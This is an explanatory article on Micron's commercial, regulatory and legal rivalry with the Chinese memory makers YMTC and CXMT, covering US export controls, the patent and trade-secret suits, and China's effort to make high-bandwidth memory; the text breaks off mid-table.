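# Micron Technology's rivalry with the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT

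## Memory chips, the three companies and the first restrictions, 2016 to 2023

Micron Technology, of Boise, Idaho, is the only large American maker of memory chips, which store data in phones, computers and data centres. For years it competed mainly with Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Kioxia of Japan. In 2016 Chinese state investors financed two new companies, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in Wuhan and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which then had another name, in Hefei. Micron has since competed with both companies, lobbied against them in Washington and fought YMTC in court.

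### How memory works and how it sells

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is a computer's fast working memory. Each cell stores a bit as an electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to refresh it constantly, and the contents vanish when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, because its cells trap the charge behind an insulator. It stores the photos on a phone and the files on a solid-state drive. Makers used to fit more data on a flash chip by shrinking the cells. When that became too hard, they began stacking the cells in layers, a design called 3D NAND, and the number of layers became a rough measure of how advanced a maker is.

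High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of several DRAM chips with vertical wires running through them, placed right beside an AI processor. Each stack has a thousand or more data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module. The extra lines matter because AI processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

Most memory chips follow common standards, so buyers can often switch between makers, and price decides many sales. A plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and its owner bears that cost even when the machines are idle. Making one more wafer (the silicon disc that chips are cut from) costs little by comparison. In a slump, each maker therefore has reason to keep producing as long as the price covers materials and power, which deepens the slump. In a boom, they all order new plants, and the new supply tends to arrive at about the same time. *Apple Wants to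 Buy Blacklisted Chinese Memory* (Duprey, 2026) describes memory as one of the most cyclical parts of the chip industry, with a history of oversupply and collapsing prices.

A private memory maker gets through slumps by saving in good years and cutting investment in bad ones. A competitor backed by governments may not have to cut. If it keeps building through a slump, prices stay low for longer and the other makers bear the losses. American officials have worried about this since the Chinese projects began, separately from any concern about military use.

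### The Chinese start-ups and the fall of Fujian Jinhua

Micron, founded in 1978, was already a big company when the newcomers appeared. For fiscal 2022, Micron (2022) reported revenue of $30.8 billion and about 48,000 employees. Tsinghua Unigroup, a partly state-owned chip group, founded YMTC in July 2016 with a planned investment of $24 billion, more than three-quarters of Micron's fiscal 2022 revenue. The other backers included the Hubei provincial government and the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the central government's chip fund. Unigroup later ran into serious financial trouble and YMTC has since passed to a different parent, but the state has continued to fund YMTC.

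Zhu Yiming founded CXMT, at first called Innotron, in May 2016 and is its chairman. The company chose to make DRAM, and by December 2019 its first plant was producing 20,000 wafers a month, a small output by industry standards. CXMT named no controlling shareholder in its 2026 share prospectus, and its largest single holding is under 22%. But investors linked to the Hefei city government together own 36.8%, and the national chip fund holds nearly 9% more.

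The third project was Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company that also set out in 2016 to make DRAM, with $5.6 billion in backing and engineering help from United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) of Taiwan. Micron accused UMC of hiring Micron employees, stealing its trade secrets and handing them to Jinhua. Jinhua responded by suing Micron in China, where a court banned the sale of some Micron chips. In October 2018, the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which cut the company off from American suppliers. The Trump administration justified the listing on economic grounds, arguing that a glut of low-priced Jinhua chips might drive the US military's American suppliers out of business. A criminal indictment of Jinhua and UMC became public days later.

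The blacklisting hurt Jinhua long before the courts ruled. UMC suspended the partnership, about 200 of the 300 engineers it had sent returned to Taiwan, and Jinhua reportedly stopped production in March 2019. UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret and agreed to pay a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it because the prosecutors had not produced enough evidence.

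CXMT broke ground on its own factory in 2017, as pressure on Jinhua was building. *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes Jinhua's fall as a cautionary example for Chinese chipmakers with global ambitions. CXMT is said to have learned from it to depend less on American technology, and in 2019 it reportedly changed its designs to lower the risk of sanctions. Even so, South Korean prosecutors have charged that former Samsung employees leaked Samsung's technology to CXMT.

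### YMTC's design and the Apple order

YMTC took a more distinctive technical route. A flash chip needs control circuits that read, write and erase its cells, and makers traditionally built the cells and circuits on the same wafer. That forces a compromise, because the heat of building a tall stack of cells is bad for fast circuits. In 2018 YMTC presented Xtacking, a design in which the cells are built on one wafer and the control circuits on another. The company treats both surfaces with plasma, joins the wafers face to face and heats them to secure the bond. In later versions the copper contacts on the two wafers bond directly to each other, a technique called hybrid bonding.

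The circuit wafer can then go through a process suited to fast logic. YMTC says this moves data in and out of the chip faster and shortens development. The drawback is that every wafer of cells needs a second wafer, and a vast number of tiny contacts have to meet when the two are joined.

YMTC rose from nothing to the front rank of flash memory makers in six years, though not smoothly. It announced mass production of 32-layer chips in late 2018 and of 64-layer chips in September 2019, then presented a 128-layer chip in April 2020. In early production, from 2020 to 2021, only 30 to 40% of the 128-layer chips were usable. By August 2022 it was showing a 232-layer chip, and in November the analysis firm TechInsights reported that YMTC had delivered 232-layer flash to the market.

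In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering YMTC as an additional supplier of flash memory. Apple later qualified the chips, meaning it tested and approved them for its phones. An order from Apple would have brought YMTC sales volume and, probably more valuable, an endorsement that other buyers would trust. It would also have given Apple more bargaining power with its established suppliers.

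Members of Congress were already campaigning against YMTC. Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Bill Hagerty had asked the Commerce Department in July 2021 to blacklist it, on the ground that it would help Beijing to drive American memory makers out of business by unfair trade. Senator Marco Rubio attacked the Apple plan in April 2022, citing what he called YMTC's ties to the Communist Party and the army, and more legislators joined in September after a report that YMTC was supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company already on the Entity List. Micron was at work too: according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2024, it lobbied the government in 2022 to block exports to YMTC. By October Apple had dropped the plan. No law had forbidden the purchase. (Apple came back to Chinese memory in 2026, when, as Hess (2026) reports in *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House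 in the middle*, it sought to use CXMT chips in devices for sale outside the United States and Micron opposed it.)

### The October 2022 rules and the blacklisting of YMTC

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that American suppliers would need a licence to equip any Chinese plant that makes flash memory of 128 layers or more, or DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the spacing between repeated features on a chip, so a smaller half-pitch means a denser chip. The bureau would presume denial for Chinese-owned plants and decide case by case for plants owned by multinational companies.

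YMTC's 128-layer and 232-layer chips were both over the limit. The chips CXMT made in 2020, at a nominal 19 nanometres, were just within it, so the rule threatened CXMT's next generation of chips more than its current one.

The bureau restricted people as well as machines. From 12 October, "US persons" needed a licence to support production at such plants. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, told companies that the term covers citizens, permanent residents, American firms with their foreign branches, and anyone on American soil. In the same briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), she explained that the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage in basic technologies such as logic and memory chips, and would now seek "as large of a lead as possible". When asked why memory was on the list,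 Kendler answered that these chips have the most national security applications. But her military examples concerned advanced logic chips and the AI that runs on them, and she largely did not argue the case for treating flash storage the same way.

On 7 October the bureau put YMTC and 30 other Chinese organisations on its Unverified List. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that officials had been unable to complete an "end-use check", an inspection to establish who uses American goods and for what. The listing was a warning, and exporters could still trade with these organisations. But they could no longer use licence exceptions, and for goods that needed no licence they first had to obtain a signed statement from the listed organisation. Some press accounts confuse this list with the Entity List and wrongly say that YMTC was added to the Entity List that October.

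YMTC's Entity listing took effect on 16 December 2022. In the Federal Register notice, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), the bureau wrote that its reasons had nothing to do with a blocked check, although the listing came ten weeks after a related warning. The bureau had announced in October that it could move a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List if Beijing went on blocking inspections for another 60 days. It took YMTC off the Unverified List only because it does not keep a company on both lists.

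The agencies' stated reason was information "indicating" a risk that YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and a firm called Hefei Core Storage Electronic would divert goods to companies already on the list, among them Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. Alper (2022), in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*, took these goods to be American technology. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), also mentioned items that the listed companies themselves produce, which in YMTC's case would be flash chips. The bureau did not publish its evidence for the diversion risk. It accused 30 of the 36 new entries of helping to modernise China's military, but YMTC was not one of them. CXMT did not appear in the notice.

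A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a name to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The listing prohibits anyone from shipping YMTC any item covered by US export rules without a licence, and the bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The restriction covers machines, spare parts, software and technology, and it also applies to foreign companies that re-export American goods. Unlike the October rules, which applied to plants above a technical threshold, the listing applies to YMTC whatever it makes. The same notice placed broader restrictions on 21 Chinese AI-chip entities by adding a rule that also covers certain foreign-made products of American technology.

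American companies could still buy finished chips from YMTC without breaking the Entity List rules. In its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security states that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company, and that the bureau has no authority over imports. It does call any dealing with such a company a red flag and advises caution. A customer could also come under the rules if it had to give YMTC controlled technical data to get the chip it wanted. In the defence act for fiscal 2023, Congress banned federal purchases of YMTC and CXMT chips. Private buyers could still purchase them, and much of the later argument in Washington has been about those buyers.

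The listing hurt YMTC at once. By February 2023 it had reportedly laid off a tenth of its staff, cancelled equipment orders and delayed its expansion, although weak demand for memory also played a part. In March the national chip fund announced that it was investing another $1.9 billion in YMTC. State-backed investors put in $7 billion in all, and by October YMTC had spent it and was raising billions more, largely to replace American machines and parts. That month TechInsights found a YMTC flash chip with the highest data density in the industry.

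Jinhua had collapsed within months of the same sanction, when it was still starting up with borrowed engineers. YMTC survived because it already had a working plant, its own design and owners willing to pay for the conversion. By July 2026 it was still on the list, but it had reportedly replaced about half its equipment with Chinese machinery and was shipping roughly a seventh of the world's flash memory, measured by storage capacity.

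### China's restriction on Micron

Beijing responded on 31 March 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet and data regulator, opened a security review of the products Micron sells in the country. The purpose was to protect the supply chain of "critical information infrastructure", according to the regulator's notice, as translated by DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project. On 21 May the regulator announced that Micron had failed the review and told operators of such infrastructure to stop buying from it. China defines the term broadly enough to include telecoms, transport and finance.

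The regulator cited "serious network security risks" but, as Reuters noted in *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*, did not describe the risks or identify the products. A US Commerce Department spokesperson replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Many observers read the decision as retaliation for the American controls, and with no technical finding made public, there is little evidence against that reading. Micron was also a convenient target because Chinese customers could buy the same kinds of chip from South Korea or at home.

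Estimates of Micron's revenue at stake in China varied with the method of counting. Reuters put China at around 10% of the company's revenue, while analysts at the bank Jefferies counted $5.2 billion, or 16%, from China and Hong Kong in the previous year. Foreign companies that assemble goods in China bought most of the chips Micron sold there. The Jefferies analysts therefore expected little damage, as Micron's main customers in China made phones and computers and few of its chips there went into servers.

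They were right about the phones, but the server business never recovered. In October 2025 Reuters reported, in *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025), that Micron would stop supplying data centres in China. It would keep two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, including the computer maker Lenovo, and go on selling to Chinese car and phone companies. Micron mostly missed out on growth. Reuters calculated from government procurement papers that Chinese investment in computing data centres had risen ninefold in a year, to 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion). The orders for memory went to Samsung, SK Hynix, YMTC and CXMT. Demand from data centres elsewhere more than made up for the loss, and Micron was reporting record revenue at the time.

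In its brief *Statement on Data Center Business in China* (2025), Micron acknowledged that the 2023 decision "has impacted" that business, and cited its assembly and test plant in Xi'an and its customer laboratories in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen as evidence that it was staying. Mainland China's share of its revenue fell from 14% in 2023 to 12.1% in 2024 and 7.1% in 2025, according to figures that Chinascope, a digest of Chinese media, took from the news site Guancha. A smaller share can still be a large sum when prices are high. *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue* (Duprey, 2026) gave that total in November 2026, but "China-linked" is a looser measure than sales to mainland customers, so the two are not directly comparable.

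## The court fight between YMTC and Micron, 2023 to 2026

YMTC sued Micron on 9 November 2023, eleven months after the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List. It filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and accused Micron of infringing eight American patents on flash memory. Both companies have since brought more cases in the United States and Europe. By December 2026 YMTC had won in Munich, but no American court had ruled on whether Micron infringes any of YMTC's patents.

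YMTC was able to sue despite being on the Entity List, which restricts what others may send to the company but does not affect its property, including US patents. Federal courts hear patent cases whatever the owner's nationality. The listing does make evidence harder to share, because a patent owner normally needs to see the defendant's confidential technical files, and sending controlled technology to YMTC requires a licence. YMTC has argued that federal courts rejected Micron's attempt to "weaponize" the list in their litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Firm Tells Patent Chief Blacklisting Is Irrelevant* (2025).

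### The California complaints

YMTC's *Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2023) targets Micron's flash chips of 96, 128, 176 and 232 layers, and the products that contain them. It alleges that Micron used YMTC's inventions without paying, to hold off a new competitor and "to gain and protect market share". In support, it quotes TechInsights as writing that YMTC had "leap-frogged Micron", but that judgement about the quality of YMTC's chips has no bearing on whether Micron's chips use the patented designs. The complaint points out that Micron's own patents cite many of YMTC's. If Micron knew of the patents and infringed them anyway, a court could raise the damages to as much as three times the loss.

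In July 2024 YMTC sued again in the same court over 11 more patents. Its *Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2024) extends the dispute to a DRAM product, Micron's DDR5 chips, which are the current generation of ordinary computer memory. The court merged the two cases a month later.

One of the 11 is US patent 11,145,666, "Staircase structure for memory device". A 3D NAND chip contains a stack of thin conducting sheets separated by insulation. Each sheet is a "word line", which controls one layer of cells and needs its own vertical wire from above. If all the sheets were the same size, a wire could reach only the top one, so makers cut the edge of the stack into steps, exposing the end of every sheet, and land a wire on each step.

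Other companies were building staircases before YMTC existed, so a patent issued in 2021 can cover only a particular arrangement of the steps. Much of the litigation is about differences this small. A slight change in how a court interprets the patent can decide whether it covers Micron's version, and an earlier publication that shows the same arrangement can invalidate the patent.

### The spyware suit and the race to Texas

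In June 2025 YMTC sued Micron again, in the federal court in Washington. It alleges that Micron funded China Tech Threat, a campaign run by the public affairs firm DCI Group that falsely claimed YMTC's chips could be used for spying. The legal claims are false advertising and unfair competition, although Tom's Hardware's *Banned China chipmaker YMTC sues Micron again, now over serious defamation claims* describes it as a defamation case. YMTC will probably have to show that the campaign was commercial promotion aimed at customers, because American law gives companies wide protection when they lobby the government, even for selfish reasons.

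In *Yangtze Memory turns up heat on Micron with UK patent suit*, the patent-litigation news site ip fray doubts the spying claim that memory chips could leak data to Beijing, because the chips cannot transmit anything. That is a fair point about a bare chip, but it is weaker for a finished solid-state drive, which also has a controller running its own software.

YMTC filed another patent suit on 6 October 2025, in the Eastern District of Texas. It accused Micron and the distributor Avnet of infringing eight more patents with flash and DRAM products, and said Micron had "lagged behind" YMTC's technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Micron Sued Again by Chinese Competitor in Memory Patent Fight* (2025). A federal judge in Texas had already upheld a $445 million jury verdict against Micron in July 2024, in a case brought by another memory company, Netlist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Micron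 Infringed 11 YMTC Semiconductor Tech Patents, Suit Says* (2024).

Micron sued in California the next day, asking for a declaration that it did not infringe the same eight patents. It called YMTC a "latecomer" that had hired at least 20 flash engineers, and called its accusations "non-credible", according to Bloomberg Law's *Micron Suit Expands Memory Patent Fight With Chinese Competitor* (2025). On 11 March 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed Micron's suit under the first-to-file rule, which lets a court drop a case when another federal court already has the same dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Micron Declaratory Action Dismissed After YMTC Filed First* (2026) notes that the two suits involved the same patents, companies and products. The order left the question of infringement to the court in Texas.

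### Micron's attack on the patents

Micron denies infringing, but its main defence in the United States has been that the Patent Office should never have granted YMTC's patents. Between April 2024 and January 2025 it filed 25 petitions for inter partes review, in which the office reviews whether a granted patent is valid. It also filed one petition for post-grant review, which allows a wider range of objections but must be requested within nine months of the patent's grant. The office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board hears both kinds of case and requires less proof than a court does. Micron has to show the board only that a patent is more likely than not invalid, while a court would require "clear and convincing" evidence.

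The California court put the infringement case on hold while the board conducted its reviews. ip fray's *Yangtze Memory urges U.S. district court to lift stay* quotes the court as saying that the reviews "will likely simplify" the questions of infringement and validity. A jury trial over a patent makes little sense when the board may cancel that patent. But the delay hurt YMTC, because the court had already set two trial dates that it could not keep.

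The results have been mixed. The board rules separately on each of a patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. In October 2025 it struck down all 18 claims that Micron had challenged in one case, according to *Micron Technology, Inc. et al. v. Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd*, a record kept by the patent-data company Patexia. Patexia lists two more rulings later that month, which struck down all 11 claims in one case and all nine in another. It also lists a July 2026 ruling that struck down 15 of 20 claims, but shows none invalidated in a decision on 18 claims two weeks later.

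Across 11 final decisions of this kind, the board invalidated 57 of the 113 challenged claims. Micron won completely in three cases and partly in three. The database lists no invalidated claims for the other five, which suggests that YMTC won them, although a blank entry is weaker evidence than a ruling. These figures do not give the number of surviving patents, because they count claims in each petition and Micron sometimes filed several petitions against one patent.

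The board's written reasons show that some of these decisions were close. In January 2026 it ruled on challenges to YMTC patents for the plug at the end of a channel, the vertical column along which a flash chip's cells sit. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the challenged claims survived one review because the earlier designs Micron cited did not make them obvious. In another review, Bloomberg Law reports, the board found the challenged claims obvious in light of earlier designs. In June 2026 the board held that challenged claims of a YMTC staircase patent were obvious, according to Bloomberg Law. Patexia's record for patent 11,145,666 lists one of three challenged claims as invalidated.

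Many of the decisions are on appeal, and the office does not formally cancel a claim until the appeals are over. In August 2025, the board also refused to open reviews of two other patents from the second complaint, numbers 11,482,532 and 10,886,291, according to *Micron Technology, Inc. et al. v. Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd* and a companion record, both from GreyB, another patent-data company. Micron therefore has to make its case against those two patents in court, although a refusal does not establish that a patent is valid.

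By October 2025, YMTC had asked the California court to restart the case for the few patents not under review. The case was still on hold in 2026, when YMTC asked the court to lift the hold.

The rulings have also caused trouble for YMTC in China. In late July 2026, Chinese social media accounts said that the Patent Office had invalidated all 19 claims of a "core" YMTC patent and that shares linked to the company had crashed. YMTC called the patent story seriously misleading and the share story a malicious invention, according to *长江存储：网传“核心 3D NAND专利全部19项权利要求被裁定无效”系严重误导性描述* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. YMTC said that its American suits involved 27 patents and 295 claims and were still in progress, but it did not say what the board had decided about the patent.

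### The Patent Office closes its door to YMTC

After Micron countersued in California over its own patents, YMTC used the same review procedure as Micron, petitioning the patent office to review two Micron flash patents. Micron replied that the Chinese government controlled YMTC and that the office should not hear the petitions. Despite these national security arguments, the office's appeal board agreed in June 2025 to consider challenges from both companies (Schliep, 2025, *Micron's National Security Arguments Fall Flat At PTAB*).

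Micron appealed to the USPTO's director, John Squires. On 10 November 2025 he gave YMTC 14 days to explain why reviewing a blacklisted company's petitions was "an appropriate use of the Office's limited resources". The USPTO's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) rests on the director's broad power to decline any petition, and nobody has a right to a review. The law professor Crouch (2025), in *Shutting the Patent Office Door*, saw the order as part of Squires's effort to turn the patent system into a tool of technology policy. YMTC answered that its place on the list had nothing to do with whether Micron's patents were valid. That is plainly right as a matter of patent law, but the order was about who may use the review procedure.

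Squires ruled against YMTC on 15 January 2026, on a different ground. A petition must name every "real party in interest", meaning anyone the petitioner is acting for or who controls the challenge. Micron had submitted evidence that state-owned enterprises wholly owned YMTC's parent company, and that Chinese officials had called YMTC state-owned. In USPTO's *Vacating the Decisions Granting Institution and Denying Institution of Inter Partes Review* (2026), Squires held that this was enough to put in dispute whether YMTC had named every real party in interest, and that YMTC then had the burden of showing it had and failed to meet it. He cancelled both reviews. YMTC could not file corrected petitions because the deadline had passed.

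Squires did not find that the Chinese government was behind the petitions. He wrote that the decision did not rely on the Entity List, but he criticised YMTC at length for not contesting its place on the list, so he had clearly considered it. He did not rule on whether Micron's two patents are valid, and YMTC can still dispute that in court.

Two months later, in a case between the display makers Tianma and LG Display, he went further and barred foreign governments, and entities in which they have a stake, from filing these petitions at all, according to *USPTO Director Bars Foreign State-Owned Companies From Filing IPR Petitions*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The ruling probably excludes YMTC permanently, given who owns its parent company. YMTC has to challenge Micron's patents in court, where the standard of proof is stricter, while Micron can still challenge YMTC's at the patent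 office.

### Europe and the Munich injunctions

An American court that finds patent infringement can award damages, but it rarely grants an injunction banning the product unless the patent owner shows that money would not repair the harm. YMTC would find that hard to show because it does little business in America. European courts grant injunctions more readily, which helps to explain why YMTC sued Micron there in October 2025.

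YMTC sued Micron in the High Court in London and in the Düsseldorf division of the Unified Patent Court, which 18 European Union countries share. One of the two Düsseldorf patents covers a circuit that keeps data signals evenly timed, and the other covers electrical contacts that run through a staircase-shaped structure in the chip. The judges had not ruled on either. The Unified Patent Court's *Procedural Order* (2026) shows that the case on the timing circuit was still in progress on 2 September.

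In March 2026, Micron denied infringement in London and argued that it had been developing its own devices before YMTC registered its rights (Vioque, 2026, *US Chipmaker Denies Stealing Chinese IP In Political Row*). Proof of earlier work can invalidate a patent if the work was public before YMTC applied for it, and even secret work may entitle Micron to carry on with what it was already doing.

Micron responded on 14 July 2026 with its own case in Britain against YMTC and three companies that sell memory products: Lexar (a brand Micron used to own), Apacer and Team Group. On the same day it sued Lexar and Apacer in the Mannheim division of the Unified Patent Court. Micron probably wants to deter such companies from using YMTC's chips, according to a Chinese patent blog cited in the Taiwanese news report *美光對長江存儲發動訟訴戰在德國踢到鐵板 遭法院裁定停售侵權晶片* (蕃新聞, 2026). The companies are thought to build these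 chips into drives and memory cards.

On 18 September, Munich Regional Court I ruled that Micron had infringed two of YMTC's German utility models and issued two injunctions against offering or selling the infringing products in Germany. TechNode's *Yangtze Memory wins first substantive injunction in 3D NAND patent fight* (2026) describes this as YMTC's first such success since the dispute began. One utility model covers a staircase structure. The other covers a barrier layer at the contacts to the word lines, which affects how reliably signals reach the memory cells, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *反击成功！长江存储德国专利战获胜* (2026).

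A utility model is similar to a patent but costs less to obtain. The German patent office registers it without checking whether the invention is new. Micron stressed this in its response, appealed, and separately challenged the validity of the rights. Its objection has some merit, since no examiner had assessed YMTC's inventions before the suit. But German judges cannot enforce a utility model they consider invalid, so the ruling implies that Micron had not persuaded the court that YMTC's rights were invalid.

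The injunctions apply only in Germany. YMTC can begin to enforce them while the appeal continues, unless the Munich Higher Regional Court suspends them.

### Micron's trade-secret case in Idaho

Later in September, Micron sued YMTC in federal court in its home state of Idaho. It alleges that YMTC deliberately recruited engineers who knew Micron's core flash technology and obtained trade secrets through them. The alleged secrets cover the main steps in making a 3D NAND chip: etching very deep and narrow holes, forming and cleaning the columns inside them, replacing temporary layers with metal gates, and joining one stack of layers to another. They also cover the circuits that move data in and out of the chip.

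Micron also alleges in its complaint that the engineers helped YMTC build a patent collection for use against Micron. Tom's Hardware's *Micron lawsuit claims Chinese memory maker YMTC poached its engineers* reports the allegation that they gave personal or family reasons for leaving and did not add their new employer to their LinkedIn profiles. Some then appeared as inventors on YMTC patents. Micron says that it owns those patents because the engineers conceived the inventions while working for it or developed them from its secrets.

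No court has tested these allegations. Hiring a competitor's engineers is legal, and people may use their general skills in a new job. If the engineers did hide their moves, that would suggest they expected trouble, but Micron would still need to show which secrets they took and where YMTC used them. The claim to the patents depends largely on when the engineers had the ideas. Their employment contracts would normally have required them to hand over any idea they had at Micron, but a later idea would belong to YMTC unless it drew on Micron's secrets. In its July statement, two months before the suit, YMTC had said that it relies on independent innovation.

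Micron made similar accusations over Fujian Jinhua, but the criminal case against that Chinese company failed for lack of evidence. Micron's task in Idaho is easier in one respect, because in a civil case it has to prove only that the alleged theft more likely than not happened. Besides damages, a win could give Micron ownership of patents, which YMTC could then not use to sue it.

| Case | Begun | Status in December 2026 |
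|---|---|---|
| YMTC v. Micron, Northern California: 19 patents | November 2023 and July 2024 | On hold; YMTC has asked the court to restart it |
| Micron's 26 challenges to YMTC's patents, US Patent Office | April 2024 to January 2025 | Mixed results; many decisions on appeal |
| YMTC's challenges to two Micron patents, US Patent Office | 2024 | Rejected in January 2026 |
| YMTC v. Micron, Washington: spyware claims | June 2025 | No ruling reported |
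| YMTC v. Micron and Avnet, Eastern Texas: eight patents | October 2025 | No infringement ruling reported |
| Micron v. YMTC, Northern California: the same eight patents | October 2025 | Dismissed in March 2026 |
| YMTC v. Micron, London | October 2025 | Micron denies infringement; no ruling reported |
| YMTC v. Micron, Unified Patent Court, Düsseldorf: two patents | October 2025 | No ruling reported |
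| YMTC v. Micron, Munich: two utility models | Decided September 2026 | Two injunctions; Micron has appealed |
| Micron v. YMTC and three sellers, Britain | July 2026 | No ruling reported |
| Micron v. Lexar, Apacer and others, Unified Patent Court, Mannheim | July 2026 | Written stage |
| Micron v. YMTC, Idaho: trade secrets and patent ownership | September 2026 | No ruling reported |

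## China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory for Huawei's AI chips, 2024 to 2026

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the memory that Chinese companies have found hardest to make. Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, relied on HBM from South Korea until the United States restricted exports in December 2024. CXMT has been trying to make a replacement. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume. Micron is one of three companies that produce it in volume.

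### Why an AI processor needs HBM

The bandwidth of a memory connection is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. A stack of HBM3, the generation that Nvidia adopted in 2022, has 1,024 lines that each run at 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of about 6,554 gigabits, or 819 gigabytes, a second. A channel of ordinary DDR5 memory has 64 lines, so at the same speed per line it carries about 51 gigabytes a second, a sixteenth as much.

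An ordinary circuit board has no room for thousands of such wires. Chipmakers therefore mount the processor and its HBM on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine copper wiring.

Language models need memory bandwidth most when generating text, because the processor has to read the model's parameters again for each new token (a word or piece of a word). Processing a prompt takes less bandwidth because the processor can work on many tokens at once. Huawei gives bandwidths of 4,000 and 1,600 gigabytes a second for the two versions of its Ascend 950 chip. If a model's parameters fill 80 gigabytes, reading them at 4,000 gigabytes a second takes 20 milliseconds, so the chip can generate at most 50 tokens a second for one user. At 1,600 gigabytes a second the limit is 20, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators recover some of the lost output by serving many users each time the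 chip reads the parameters.

### How makers build a stack

A memory maker starts with the DRAM dies, the pieces of silicon that will form the stack. It etches thousands of deep, narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with copper to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hair. Another etch exposes the buried ends of the copper.

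The maker tests the dies, cuts them from the wafer, and stacks eight, twelve or more on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Tiny solder bumps usually join the layers. The maker then tests the finished stack, and a packaging company mounts it beside the processor.

Each extra layer adds a bond that can fail and ruin the stack. If, hypothetically, 97% of bonds succeeded and a single failure made the whole stack useless, 78% of eight-layer stacks (0.97⁸) and 69% of twelve-layer stacks would survive bonding. A failed stack also wastes the good dies inside it. Testing dies before stacking them matters even more. If a tenth of the dies were faulty and nobody removed them, only 43% of eight-layer stacks would contain eight good ones.

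CXMT loses chips both in making the dies and in stacking and packaging them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, assumed in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35% of the dies for its eight-layer HBM3 are usable and that 70% of the stacking and packaging succeeds, for an overall yield of about 25%. They call stacking the main obstacle, but in their model CXMT loses more in making the dies. HBM dies fail more often than ordinary DRAM dies because they are larger and have to meet stricter requirements.

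### The December 2024 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until the end of the month to comply with its provisions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule requires a licence to send China any HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. All the HBM then in production exceeded that limit. An HBM3 stack, which covers a little over 100 square millimetres, carries around 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The bureau measured bandwidth by area so that suppliers could not avoid the rule by selling more, smaller stacks.

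The bureau presumes denial when the buyer is a Chinese company, including its operations abroad. It presumes approval for foreign companies' sites in China. Older, slower HBM that American or allied companies send out for packaging is exempt, but the exporter has to track the stacks and investigate if more than 1% go missing.

The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix through the "foreign direct product" provisions, which apply American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Chip plants everywhere use such tools. In a passage about chipmaking equipment, the bureau wrote that exporters could presume any chip was made with American tools. The rule therefore closed the Chinese market to all three large HBM makers, and Micron gained no Chinese orders from the ban on its Korean competitors.

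HBM already attached to a processor falls under the separate limits on AI chips, and this distinction has left a loophole for smugglers. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries in third countries who ship partly assembled modules to China, where buyers remove the HBM and fit it to Chinese processors.

The same package restricted the tools for making HBM. It put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. CXMT was not among the 140, so its suppliers did not face the blanket restriction that applies to YMTC, but they still needed a licence to equip any CXMT plant that made advanced DRAM.

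The bureau also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. The 2022 definition set a half-pitch limit of 18 nanometres, but a maker could stay within it and still store more data per square millimetre by redesigning its cells or stacking its dies. The new definition used the area of a memory cell and the amount of data per square millimetre. A later revision tightened both limits and added any die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. The via threshold covers HBM dies regardless of their density.

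Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has listed which stacking tools China can still buy. The list concerns a Huawei plan to stack processor chips, but making HBM involves many of the same steps. The table combines that list with the bureau's rule.

| Step | American controls on the tools |
|---|---|
| Making the DRAM dies | Licence needed for plants that make advanced DRAM |
| Etching the vertical holes | Partial: they cover Lam Research's tools but not Tokyo Electron's |
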